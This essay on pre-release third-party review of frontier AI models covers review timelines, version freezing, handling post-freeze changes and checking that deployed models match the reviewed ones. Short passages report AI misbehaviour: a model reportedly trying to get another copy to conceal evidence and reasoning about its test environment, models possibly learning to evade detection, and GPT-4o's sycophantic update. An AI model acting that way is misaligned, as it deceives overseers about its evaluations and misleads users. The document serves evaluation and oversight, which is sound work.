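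The end of the review period also needs a definition. If the period ends when the reviewers send their report, the developer can release the model an hour later without having read the report. A better rule would delay release until the promised number of days has passed and the developer has answered the report in writing.

### A fixed floor, tiers or a list of tasks

The simplest guarantee is a fixed floor, which gives every release the same minimum number of days of review. Anyone who knows when the review period started and when the model came out can check it. But a floor of 20 days would delay a minor update as much as a new flagship, and it might still be too short for a model that needs new tests. It would also give the developer a reason to argue that an update doesn't count as a release.

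A tiered floor sets different minimums according to risk or novelty. AEF‑1, a 2025 standard that miclchen quotes, says evaluators often need at least 20 business days for "substantially novel systems", which implies that familiar ones may need less. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says the right mix of outside work depends partly on how close a model is to a danger threshold and where people will use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes levels of assurance from time-limited audits to continuous verification. A developer could, for example, promise 10 days for a small update to a model that reviewers already know, 20 for a new flagship and 30 for a model that needs new tests or is near a danger threshold.

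Tiers are difficult to use because someone has to choose one before the review has shown what the model can do. METR treated GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max as an incremental improvement on GPT‑5, partly because OpenAI said the model's abilities were in line with the computing power used to train it. METR's own results supported this. But a developer that wanted a shorter review could make the same claim about a much more capable model, and the reviewers would not yet have any results to dispute it.

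The EU Code's rules on risk assessment address a similar problem by having signatories run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, the results of which can lead to a deeper assessment or a full one. A tiered guarantee could work the same way, with reviewers moving the model to a longer tier if its scores are higher than expected. The shortest tier would have to last long enough to produce those scores. In the illustrative schedule, automated tests finish on day 6, so a five-day tier would end before reviewers knew whether the model needed a longer one. Ten days would allow for set-up, the tests, a two-day report and the developer's response.

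A third option is to promise a list of completed tasks instead of a number of days. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests tasks that might go on the list. Testers should usually give the model a web browser and a way to run code. They should also allow many attempts where a real attacker could make them, and read transcripts to find and fix flaws in the test that made the model fail. With a task list, the review gets shorter if better tools let reviewers automate part of the work.

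But reviewers can complete a list of tasks without being thorough. Reading ten transcripts would satisfy "read transcripts", so each item needs a quantity, such as 3,000 runs, a random sample of 200 transcripts or 80 hours of red-teaming. Even then, a developer in a hurry can press reviewers to call a task finished, whereas it can't dispute whether a date has passed.

The best of these options is probably to combine a tiered minimum period with a task list, and to allow release only when the period has ended and the tasks are done. The minimum period protects reviewers from pressure to finish early, and the task list delays release if a fault has used up review time. This combination is more complicated to write and to check. It could also leave reviewers idle if they finish early, so the guarantee might let them waive the remaining days, though reviewers who depend on the developer for future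 access might feel obliged to do so.

### When the reviewers are busy

The illustrative schedule assumes that a team is free when the model arrives. Suppose one team reviews ten releases a year and spends 20 business days on each. If the models arrive at random, the average one waits about 40 business days before its review begins, even though the team is busy for only 200 of the year's 250 business days, or 80% of the time.

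The waiting time comes from a standard formula in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of arrivals per day and $S$ the length of a review in days. The team is busy for a share $\rho = \lambda S$ of its time, and the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho S}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

Ten arrivals in 250 days make $\lambda = 0.04$. With 20-day reviews, $\rho = 0.8$, and the wait is $0.8 \times 20 / (2 \times 0.2) = 40$ days. The denominator shrinks as the team gets busier, so the wait grows much faster than the length of the review:

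| Days per review | Share of time busy | Average wait in business days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | about 3 |
| 15 | 60% | about 11 |
| 20 | 80% | 40 |
| 24 | 96% | 288 |

If every review needed the four-day rerun, the average wait would be longer than a working year, as the last row shows. Even if only one in four did, the average would rise from 40 days to about 56.

The formula rests on several assumptions. One team handles one model at a time, in order of arrival, and every review takes equally long. Models arrive independently of one another, at the same average rate all year. No developer gives up and releases its model without a review. The formula gives a long-run average wait, so waits would be shorter at first if the team started the year with an empty queue.

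Some of these assumptions make the problem look worse than it is. Developers know roughly when a model will be ready and can book reviewers in advance. If the ten models arrived exactly 25 days apart, none of them would wait. But releases may come in clusters, which would make the waits longer. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists nine reports in 2025, six of them between 31 January and 16 April. These dates are only a rough guide to how requests arrive, because they are publication dates and three of the nine reports involved no cooperation with a developer.

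A developer with a launch date is unlikely to wait 40 days for a team to become free. It would look for other reviewers, ask the busy ones to work faster or launch without a review. The Federal Reserve's validation backlog suggests that a longer guaranteed review could then mean fewer models get reviewed, unless somebody pays for more staff. Adding a second team would cut the average wait from 40 days to about two, if the two teams shared the same ten releases and spent 20 days on each.

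A developer that promises 20 days of review should therefore book the reviewers before it sets a launch date. The contract should include the expected start date and the consequences of delivering the model late, because a two-week delay could run into the reviewers' next booking. The reviewers could charge for the idle days, or the developer could lose its place and wait for the next free slot. Either would be better than shortening the review.

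## Choosing the version to freeze and handling later changes

Once a developer has booked its reviewers, it has to decide exactly what to give them. It needs to freeze more than the weights, because they are only one part of the product users get. It also needs a rule for changes made after the handover, since some are almost inevitable.

### The parts of a version

A developer that promises "the exact model" should record at least seven things:

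| Part | What to record | How a change could overturn a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The saved file | More training could teach the model a skill that reviewers found it lacked |
| System prompt | The full text for each product | Without a safety instruction, the model could give harmful answers that reviewers never saw |
| Tools and memory | Every tool the model can use and what it remembers about a user | A web browser could supply the step that the model got wrong |
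| Filters | Software version and the score at which each filter blocks a request | A looser setting could let through a jailbreak that the filter used to stop |
| Reasoning effort | The effort levels on offer and the token limit | A model that failed with a low limit could succeed with a high one |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings | More randomness could bring out rare harmful answers |
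| Numerical precision | The number format of the parameters | Rounding the parameters to save money could weaken a skill or a refusal |

The same change can affect one model and not another. The launch candidate of o3 scored 7% higher on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge when it had a web browser, but OpenAI found no gain for o4-mini. Reviewers therefore can't assume a new tool is harmless because it made no difference to another model.

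Reasoning effort can matter even at very high token limits. The Decoder reports that when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt.

The most familiar sampling setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, and at temperature 1 it picks in proportion to its probabilities. If a model has a 98% chance of beginning its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, a reviewer would see a refusal every time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, about one attempt in 50 would begin some other way. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, used temperature 1 in their joint test of OpenAI's o1 because it had performed best in simple trials.

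Developers already know this. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* warned that the model's performance in use could differ from its test results because of system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. The European Commission's Code, which defines a model as a family of versions, also recognises that surrounding software and computing resources affect risk.

Reviewers can't test every combination of settings, since three effort levels, two system prompts and two sets of tools already make 12. Reviewers could run capability tests with the strongest settings any customer can buy, and test safeguards with both the default settings and the most permissive ones. The contract should list these combinations so that a developer can't later claim that reviewers covered a setting they didn't test.

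### Why reviewers need two versions

Capability tests need a helpful-only model, because a refusal can hide a skill. A failure by this model is also more informative, because an attacker who must first get past refusals will probably do no better with the same tools and effort.

OpenAI made this comparison when it tested o3 and o4-mini on a simulated attack against a small online shop. It ran the models with and without refusals, and with and without a web browser. No version completed the attack unaided or with hints, so refusals alone couldn't explain the failure. The models succeeded fairly often when OpenAI gave them part of the solution code.

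Reviewers need the release candidate to test both safeguards and tendencies. A helpful-only model is the wrong version for testing safeguards because the developer has removed some of them. It is also a poor guide to tendencies, because the training that stops it refusing could change other behavior, such as how readily it breaks a user's rules to finish a task.

The developer should therefore freeze both the release candidate and a helpful-only model made from it. If the helpful-only model comes from an earlier snapshot, as it mostly did for the work of Anthropic's biology experts on Mythos 5.1, the reviewers should compare the two models on harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones, such as correcting an ordinary laboratory protocol, because neither model is likely to refuse these. If the release candidate does clearly better, the helpful-only results probably understate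 what the release candidate can do.

### The o1 system card

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024, three months after a preview version. In several tests in the system card, o1 did worse than the preview, which puzzled people who had found it better in use. The analyst Dylan Patel suspected that OpenAI had shortened o1's thinking time or rounded its parameters too far. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said instead that the company had run its preparedness evaluations on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions.

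Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, collected these exchanges and criticised OpenAI for publishing results under the name of a model it hadn't tested. He asked the company which results applied to the released o1 and to o1 pro, a stronger version, but had received no substantive answer two days later. He also couldn't tell how long the final version had been "locked" before release.

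Roon's defence was that rapid progress meant OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous rather than to show off its abilities. But Roon also said that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". A weaker checkpoint's low score can't certify a stronger model unless the score is far enough below the danger threshold to allow for the improvement. It may have been in this case, since even Mowshowitz would have been surprised if o1 had reached OpenAI's "High" danger level, but the public had no way to check.

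Mowshowitz wrongly assumed that METR had tested the final o1, because METR's results were more impressive than OpenAI's. METR said that it had tested an earlier checkpoint and that OpenAI had disclosed this in the system card. Developers should print the version beside each result, since even a close reader can get this wrong.

The earlier checkpoint's scores were especially hard to carry over because many of its failures were spurious. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were of this kind, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. At that rate, if a model failed 60 of 100 attempts, about 42 of the failures would be spurious. A later checkpoint that turned half of those 42 into successes would raise the success rate from 40% to 61% without any new skill in the subject being tested.

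US AISI and UK AISI also had trouble with o1's tool use. They adjusted their prompts, added ways for the model to recover from errors, and reran the full set of tests. On UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks for technical non-experts, o1 solved 79% within ten attempts, compared with 90% for the best older model. The institutes warned that a version better at using tools might score higher, and that the version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release.

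The institutes' report is also ambiguous about which version of o1 they tested. They call it a version "released on Dec 5, 2024" in one place and an early version in another. An identifier for each checkpoint would have removed the ambiguity.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In April, AISI reported that the model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's post as quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

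The success rate doubled, but this isn't good evidence that the newer checkpoint was better at the task. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37, meaning that two equally capable checkpoints would show a gap at least this large by chance about 37% of the time.

Ten attempts are also too few to show that two checkpoints are the same. If the true success rate did rise from 30% to 60%, a test with ten runs of each checkpoint would reach the usual 5% level of significance only about 12% of the time. AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A developer that ran two versions ten times each and reported "no significant difference" would therefore have almost no evidence that they perform the same.

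The newer checkpoint also solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the earlier one had never solved it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value would be about 0.21, so this doesn't prove a difference between the checkpoints either. Even one success is enough to prove that the newer checkpoint can complete the attack, though, and a release decision may depend on that.

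Reviewers can learn more from each run by counting partial progress. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Averaging the steps completed usually reveals a change in fewer runs than counting complete successes, because it distinguishes a run that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 3.

### When an earlier checkpoint is good enough

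METR had access only to an earlier checkpoint of GPT‑4.5, as have many other reviewers with the models they tested. Results from an earlier checkpoint can still support a release if the score is well below the danger threshold, the developer limits further training, and the final version passes a short comparison run. The developer and reviewers should agree on these three conditions before either side knows which terms would suit it.

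For example, suppose an earlier checkpoint completes 10% of a set of attack tasks, and reviewers would worry if a model completed 40%. They agree that the checkpoint's result will apply to the final version if that version stays below 25%, which leaves a margin of 15 percentage points for tasks they didn't think of. The developer promises no more than three days of further training, none of it on cybersecurity.

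The reviewers then run the final version 100 times, and it succeeds 12 times. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 20%, so the earlier result still holds. If they ran it only ten times and it succeeded once, the upper end would be above 40%, and they couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the danger line.

The margin should depend on how fast the ability is growing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow by about 16% in a month, though AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 substantially exceeded the trend. The trend is also across different models, and extra training of one model could have a larger or smaller effect.

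An earlier checkpoint isn't good enough if its score is already near the threshold or if later training targets the skill under review. It also isn't good enough for testing refusals or tendencies, which post-training can change quickly. And if the checkpoint has trouble using its tools, as with o1, reviewers can't tell how far below the threshold it is.

OpenAI partly followed this approach with o3 and o4-mini. It tested intermediate checkpoints during training, then ran a final set of automated tests on the launch candidates. The final tests are a sensible comparison run for skills that a computer can score, but they can't replace manual red-teaming by outside experts.

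Reviewers should get early checkpoints as well as the frozen one, because testing during development may reveal problems that don't show in the finished model. In its summary of METR's findings on o3, OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders can give only limited assurances about a model's safety if they don't test it until after training.

### How EU banks classify changes

EU banks often change the capital models that their supervisors have approved, so they need a way to decide which changes require permission again. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes into three classes:

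| Class | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Material change | Get the supervisor's permission first |
| Smaller change that needs prior notice | Notify the supervisor two months ahead, or two weeks ahead for market-risk models |
| Any other change | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

The two-week period dates from a 2015 amendment. In July 2025, the Commission adopted separate rules for a newer kind of market-risk model, and these rules keep the division between approval and notification, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on RTS specifying the conditions for assessing the materiality* (2025).

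The regulation uses both a list of important changes and numerical thresholds. A change to a credit-risk model is material if it is on the list, or if it reduces risk-weighted exposures (the bank's loans, adjusted for risk) by 1.5% across the whole group or by 15% for the loans the model covers. A 5% reduction for those loans requires two months' notice. Only reductions count towards these thresholds, because a lower figure lets the bank hold less capital. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a change that makes the model more capable or loosens its safeguards.

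Banks also may not split a material change into several smaller ones, and when in doubt they must put a change in the higher class. Both rules make scrutiny harder to avoid. A bank that applies for permission must submit its independent validation report and the version numbers of the old and new models.

The system has been slow. In March 2026, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these rules, proposed treating fewer changes as material. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) explains that requests for approval had strained supervisors and unduly delayed improvements to models. The proposal would keep fundamental changes, such as a complete redesign, in the top class whatever their numerical effect, but many others would need permission only if they crossed a numerical limit. An AI guarantee that restarted the review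 for every small edit would probably run into the same trouble, with even fewer qualified reviewers.

### A procedure for changes after the freeze

An AI developer could use a shorter version of the banks' procedure. Before changing any part of the frozen version, the developer would record the change, the reason for it and the identifiers of the old and new versions. It would then propose a class for the change, and the lead reviewer would have one business day to choose a higher one. EBA explains that supervisors use the two months' notice that banks give similarly, to challenge a bank's classification, but two months would be too long for a four-week review.

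| Class | Typical changes | What happens to the release |
|---|---|---|
| No re-review | Changes that can't affect what the model receives or produces, such as a new logo on the website | It goes ahead, with an entry in the log |
| Narrow re-review | Changes to a prompt, filter, tool or setting | It waits until reviewers have repeated the tests that the change could affect |
| Restarted clock | More training, or replacement of a main safeguard | The minimum review period begins again |

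Each proposed version should be compared with the one the reviewers tested, not just with the latest edit. Otherwise ten small changes could add up to a large one without anyone reviewing the total. The contract should also say when a narrow re-review leads to a restart, for instance if a score falls outside the agreed margin.

#### A reworded system prompt

Suppose that on day 15 the developer changes an instruction in the prompt from "Decline requests for help with hacking" to "Be careful with requests about hacking", because users find the model too strict. The weights haven't changed, so the helpful-only capability results are still valid. The results on refusals may no longer be valid, and the results on tendencies may not be either if the reviewers measured them with the old prompt.

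This calls for a narrow re-review, which might take two days. Reviewers would run the same harmful requests with both prompts and read the answers that differ. If they see no harmful answers in 300 independent attempts with the new prompt, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers to requests of that kind is below about 1%. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would probably need only a short automated check, but reviewers should see the exact edit before agreeing to that.

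#### A new filter

Now suppose the developer adds a filter that blocks requests to write malicious software. If it only blocks requests and nothing else changes, it shouldn't give an attacker anything new. The capability results again remain valid, and the reviewers could spend about three days repeating jailbreaks that worked before and trying to rephrase requests to get past the filter.

A filter that the developer describes as an extra protection could still make the product less safe if it replaced an older one, or if the developer relaxed the model's refusals because it trusted the filter to catch everything. In either case, the reviewers would need to repeat their full red-teaming of the safeguards, which takes ten days in the illustrative schedule, and the review period would restart.

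#### Another week of reinforcement learning

On day 12 of a 20-day review, the developer decides to train the model for five more business days to make it better at long computer tasks. The extra training could change its skills, refusals and tendencies, so the review restarts when the new version and a matching helpful-only model arrive. The earliest release moves from day 20 to day 37 (12 + 5 + 20). If the reviewers can reuse their set-up, they might save two days.

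The developer could ask for an exception if it had agreed on a margin before the training began. Four days of automated tests would show whether the main scores had stayed within that margin. But this training targets an ability that matters for cyberattacks, so the reviewers should refuse the exception for findings about that ability even if the automated scores look similar. The developer can avoid the delay by finishing training before it hands the model over.

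### When the review finds the fault

Faults that the reviewers themselves find are harder to handle. Suppose on day 12 they discover that a certain kind of role play gets the model to help with hacking. If every fix restarts the review period, the developer has a reason to leave the fault in place or insist that it isn't serious. But if fixes need no re-review, the developer could release a model that differs from the reviewed one in the same area where the reviewers found the fault.

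A developer can often repair a fault like this with a filter, which needs only a narrow re-review. If it retrains the model instead, the review should restart in full by default, but the reviewers could accept a shorter one if the retraining was brief and aimed only at the fault. They would still have to check more than the original role play, because the model may have become easier to trick in another way. The contract could set aside five days for these checks, much as the Federal Reserve set aside three weeks to check fixes to its stress-test models.

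The reviewers should also keep some of their examples secret. If they find 40 prompts that expose the fault, they might give the developer 25 and keep 15. A retrained model that refuses all 25 but only three of the other 15 has mostly learned to recognise the examples. If it refuses nearly all 40, the fix is more likely to be real.

This method is less convincing when the fault is a tendency to deceive or to get around restrictions. In its report on GPT‑5.6 Sol, METR argued that far fewer signs of bad behaviour in future models could be more worrying, because the models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and METR had seen the model reason about its test environment.

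Retraining could therefore remove the evidence of such a fault without removing the fault itself. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. For a serious tendency of this kind, the review period should restart, and the developer should show reviewers how it trained the fix and what its internal monitoring has found since. If the developer can't do that, it could release an older reviewed model or withhold the feature that makes the tendency dangerous.

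### GPT‑4o's flattery update

Models also change after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the new version within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

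Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of its skills and behaviour, checked for misuse and dangerous health advice, and had experts talk to the model. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated results were generally good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

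The cause seems to have been a combination of changes. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with improvements to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A developer whose reviewers approved each change separately could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to copy the EU's ban on splitting changes.

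Under the procedure above, the new training would have restarted the review clock. That might not have been enough, because more time doesn't help much if nobody is testing for the problem. The testers did notice something, but they lacked the standing to stop the launch. OpenAI later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the numbers look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase for some updates.

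OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin's view that prompting alone can't undo sycophancy that training has put into the weights. OpenAI could recover quickly because it still had the older model. A guarantee should require developers to keep the last reviewed version ready to run whenever they release an update.

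## Checking that the released model is the reviewed one

A developer that has frozen a checkpoint still has to show that customers get that checkpoint. It can do so in four steps:

1. At handover, an engineer computes a hash of the weights (a short code that identifies the file) and signs a list of every other component.
2. Someone outside the launch team keeps a copy of both.
3. On release day, that person compares them with what the servers will load.
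4. After release, reviewers send prompts to the live service and compare its answers with those they collected during the review.

The first three steps are precise and take little effort, but they only check files. Sampling the live service gives weaker evidence, though it tests the system customers use.

### Hashes and component lists

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single parameter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match means the files are identical. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so the developer can give the hash to a contracted reviewer, or publish it, without revealing the model.

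Hashing a short text, such as a system prompt, may not keep it secret, because someone could guess the wording, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeping the number secret until the comparison.

A standard format for the component list already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a single signed list of hashes, one for each weight file, configuration file and other part of a model. The developer signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, notes that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it. Checking the list could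 therefore reveal an accidental substitution as well as a deliberate one.

A valid signature doesn't show that the list is complete. If the developer leaves a filter off the list, later comparisons won't reveal changes to it, so the lead reviewer should check the list against the product before the review period starts. The launch team shouldn't hold the only copy of the list, because anyone who can replace both the model and the recorded hash can make them match.

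The hashes can also differ for harmless reasons. Developers often round a model's parameters to fewer bits to save memory (quantisation), or split the file across several machines. Either step changes the hash, and the new hash doesn't show how large the change was. The simplest solution is to convert the model before handover, so that reviewers test the version that will be released. Otherwise, the developer should record both hashes and keep the conversion program, so that an internal reviewer can rerun it and confirm that the released file came from the reviewed one.

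### Right weights, wrong service

A server could load a different file after the comparison. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes addressing this by checking the model on the same hardware that runs it. But the reviewed weights can still give wrong answers if the software around them is faulty, much as spreadsheet errors spoiled a risk model that JPMorgan had approved.

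Anthropic had this problem in August 2025. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. In another fault, parts of the calculation used 16-bit precision and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most likely and drop that token altogether. Anthropic's attempt to fix this exposed a further bug. The company blamed its infrastructure for all of these problems, so a hash of the weights would presumably have matched throughout.

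Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Outside reviewers testing a sample of prompts could easily have missed it too. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Users who reached a wrong server tended to keep reaching it, so a reviewer who sent 1,000 prompts in one session might have encountered the fault on nearly every prompt or on none. Reviewers should spread their prompts over different sessions, platforms and times of day.

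They should also test each product separately. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding tool worse but left the API unaffected, so a reviewer who sampled only the API would have missed them. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

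### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can link a file to the machine that runs it. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an area that even the machine's operating system can't read. The hardware hashes the software that starts there and signs the hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how someone elsewhere can use the signed hashes to check that a machine is running the expected code.

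A developer can use attestation without showing anyone its weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until a server's report passes inspection and a separate service releases the key. For a frozen checkpoint, the reviewers would hold the hash of the weights and the expected measurements of the serving software, and each server would have to match them before it received the key. The reviewers would see only hashes and signed reports.

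In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a small prototype that also covers the tests. The developer loads an encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware signs a record that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test. When a customer uses the service, software in the sealed area runs the model only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed record that ties it to the audited model.

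The prototype ran a model with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits, on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the sealed area and $0.12 for the unquantised model on a graphics processor (GPU). Doing without a GPU therefore raised the cost by a larger factor than the sealed area did. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using suitable GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times.

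Frontier models run on many GPUs at once, which makes attestation harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted report from one chip might tell auditors too little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged that attestation still needed research and development before it was good enough for governance, partly because, as far as it knew, GPUs couldn't yet be attested in groups. That point may be out of date, since NVIDIA advertises protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 central processors in its Vera Rubin system. But the programme of CC Summit (2026), a conference on this technology, lists a June talk by NVIDIA on the challenge of attesting dozens of chips and switches as one system. NVIDIA's claim also doesn't come from an independent test with a frontier model.

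According to *EnclaveX* (2026), NVIDIA's GPU attestation confirms that a chip is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper GPU running in protected mode. The attestation doesn't identify the model, so other software in the sealed area has to hash the weights as it loads them. Filters often run on separate machines, which would need their own attestation reports.

Companies mostly designed this technology to protect a model's owner from whoever runs the servers, but in a release check the owner is the party being examined. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes the case in which the model provider itself supplies malicious software, so reviewers would have to inspect the serving software before accepting its measurements. Intel (2025) also considers some physical attacks outside the scope of its protection, acknowledging research by Georgia Tech and Purdue University on reading encrypted memory through a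 device attached to the memory connection. A developer with its own data centre has the physical access these attacks require, so hosting the model with a cloud company would reduce the risk.

For a smaller model, attestation is already a commercial product. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that runs the company's models in sealed environments and uses Intel to verify the attestation reports. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical alternative, could show which model produced an answer without requiring trust in any chip maker, but it is far too slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At one step per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove.

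### A simple check on harmful answers

Without attestation, reviewers can compare the live service's behaviour with what they saw in the review. Suppose they sent 1,000 harmful requests to the frozen version and got 20 harmful answers, a rate of 2%. After release they send 1,000 such requests to the live service and get 50 harmful answers, or 5%. The usual test for a difference between two rates is

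$$z = \frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of prompts, and $\bar p$ is the overall rate, here 3.5%. This gives $z = 0.03/0.0082 \approx 3.65$. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear less than once in 3,000 comparisons.

With only 100 prompts on each side, the same rates mean 2 harmful answers against 5, and $z$ falls to about 1.15. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The data would fit anything from a 2-point fall to an 8-point rise, so they wouldn't settle the question. An 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 2% to 5% would require about 590 prompts on each side.

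The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the reviewers judged both sets by the same standard. If they used one AI model to grade answers in March and a newer one in May, the change of grader could explain the difference. If they save the original answers, they can regrade both sets with the same model.

If the reviewed and released models give harmful answers at clearly different rates, something has changed, but the difference doesn't show whether it was the weights, the prompt or a filter. Similar rates are less informative, because two quite different models could both give harmful answers 2% of the time.

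### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the wording of answers instead, which can reveal changes that don't affect any particular score. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts, typically 20 to 25.
2. Collect about 10 answers per prompt from a trusted reference copy and the same number from the live service, with the same sampling settings.
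3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Check whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do.
5. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "live" many times and repeat the calculation. If a gap as large as the real one appears in fewer than, say, 5% of the shuffles, conclude that the sources differ.

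The measure in the fourth step is called the maximum mean discrepancy. With $k$ as the average number of matching positions, $R$ as the reference and $L$ as the live service, it is

$$D = k_{RR} + k_{LL} - 2k_{RL}.$$

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two live answers also match at 12, and a reference answer matches a live one at 9. Then $D = 12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. If the sources were the same, all three averages would be about equal and $D$ would be close to zero.

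In simulations with about 250 answers from each model, the test detected changes such as quantisation and hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much weaker at telling a 16-bit version of a model from a 32-bit one. When a model was given one extra pass of training on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training used computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. This is encouraging for anyone worried about training after the freeze.

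Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which companies offer a model, in summer 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, using four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Eleven of the 31 differed from Meta's weights, some by more than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers say no provider saw the results before publication.

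Quantisation, a watermark or a badly implemented sampling setting could also make an endpoint fail the test, so the result doesn't mean that 11 endpoints served the wrong model. All of these are still worth knowing about in a safety review if nobody tested them.

Gao and colleagues used Llama's public weights as a reference, but outsiders have no such reference for a closed model. Contracted reviewers can create one by saving 250 answers to unpublished prompts while they still have access to the frozen version, then comparing them with the released model's answers. They should also record the settings, or they may later mistake a change in temperature for a change of model.

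### Subtle and partial changes

Text-only tests performed worse in later work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell original models from 8-bit copies, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. In the same study, Gao and colleagues' test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The 77.4% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for every model and change.

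Serving several versions at once is harder still to detect. If one request in ten went to a model with a 5% harmful-answer rate and the rest went to the reviewed model at 2%, the overall rate would be 2.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, reviewers would need to send nearly 37,000 prompts to the reviewed model and as many to the released service. This could happen without any dishonesty, for instance during a gradual rollout, so the component list should include every version in service and its share of the traffic.

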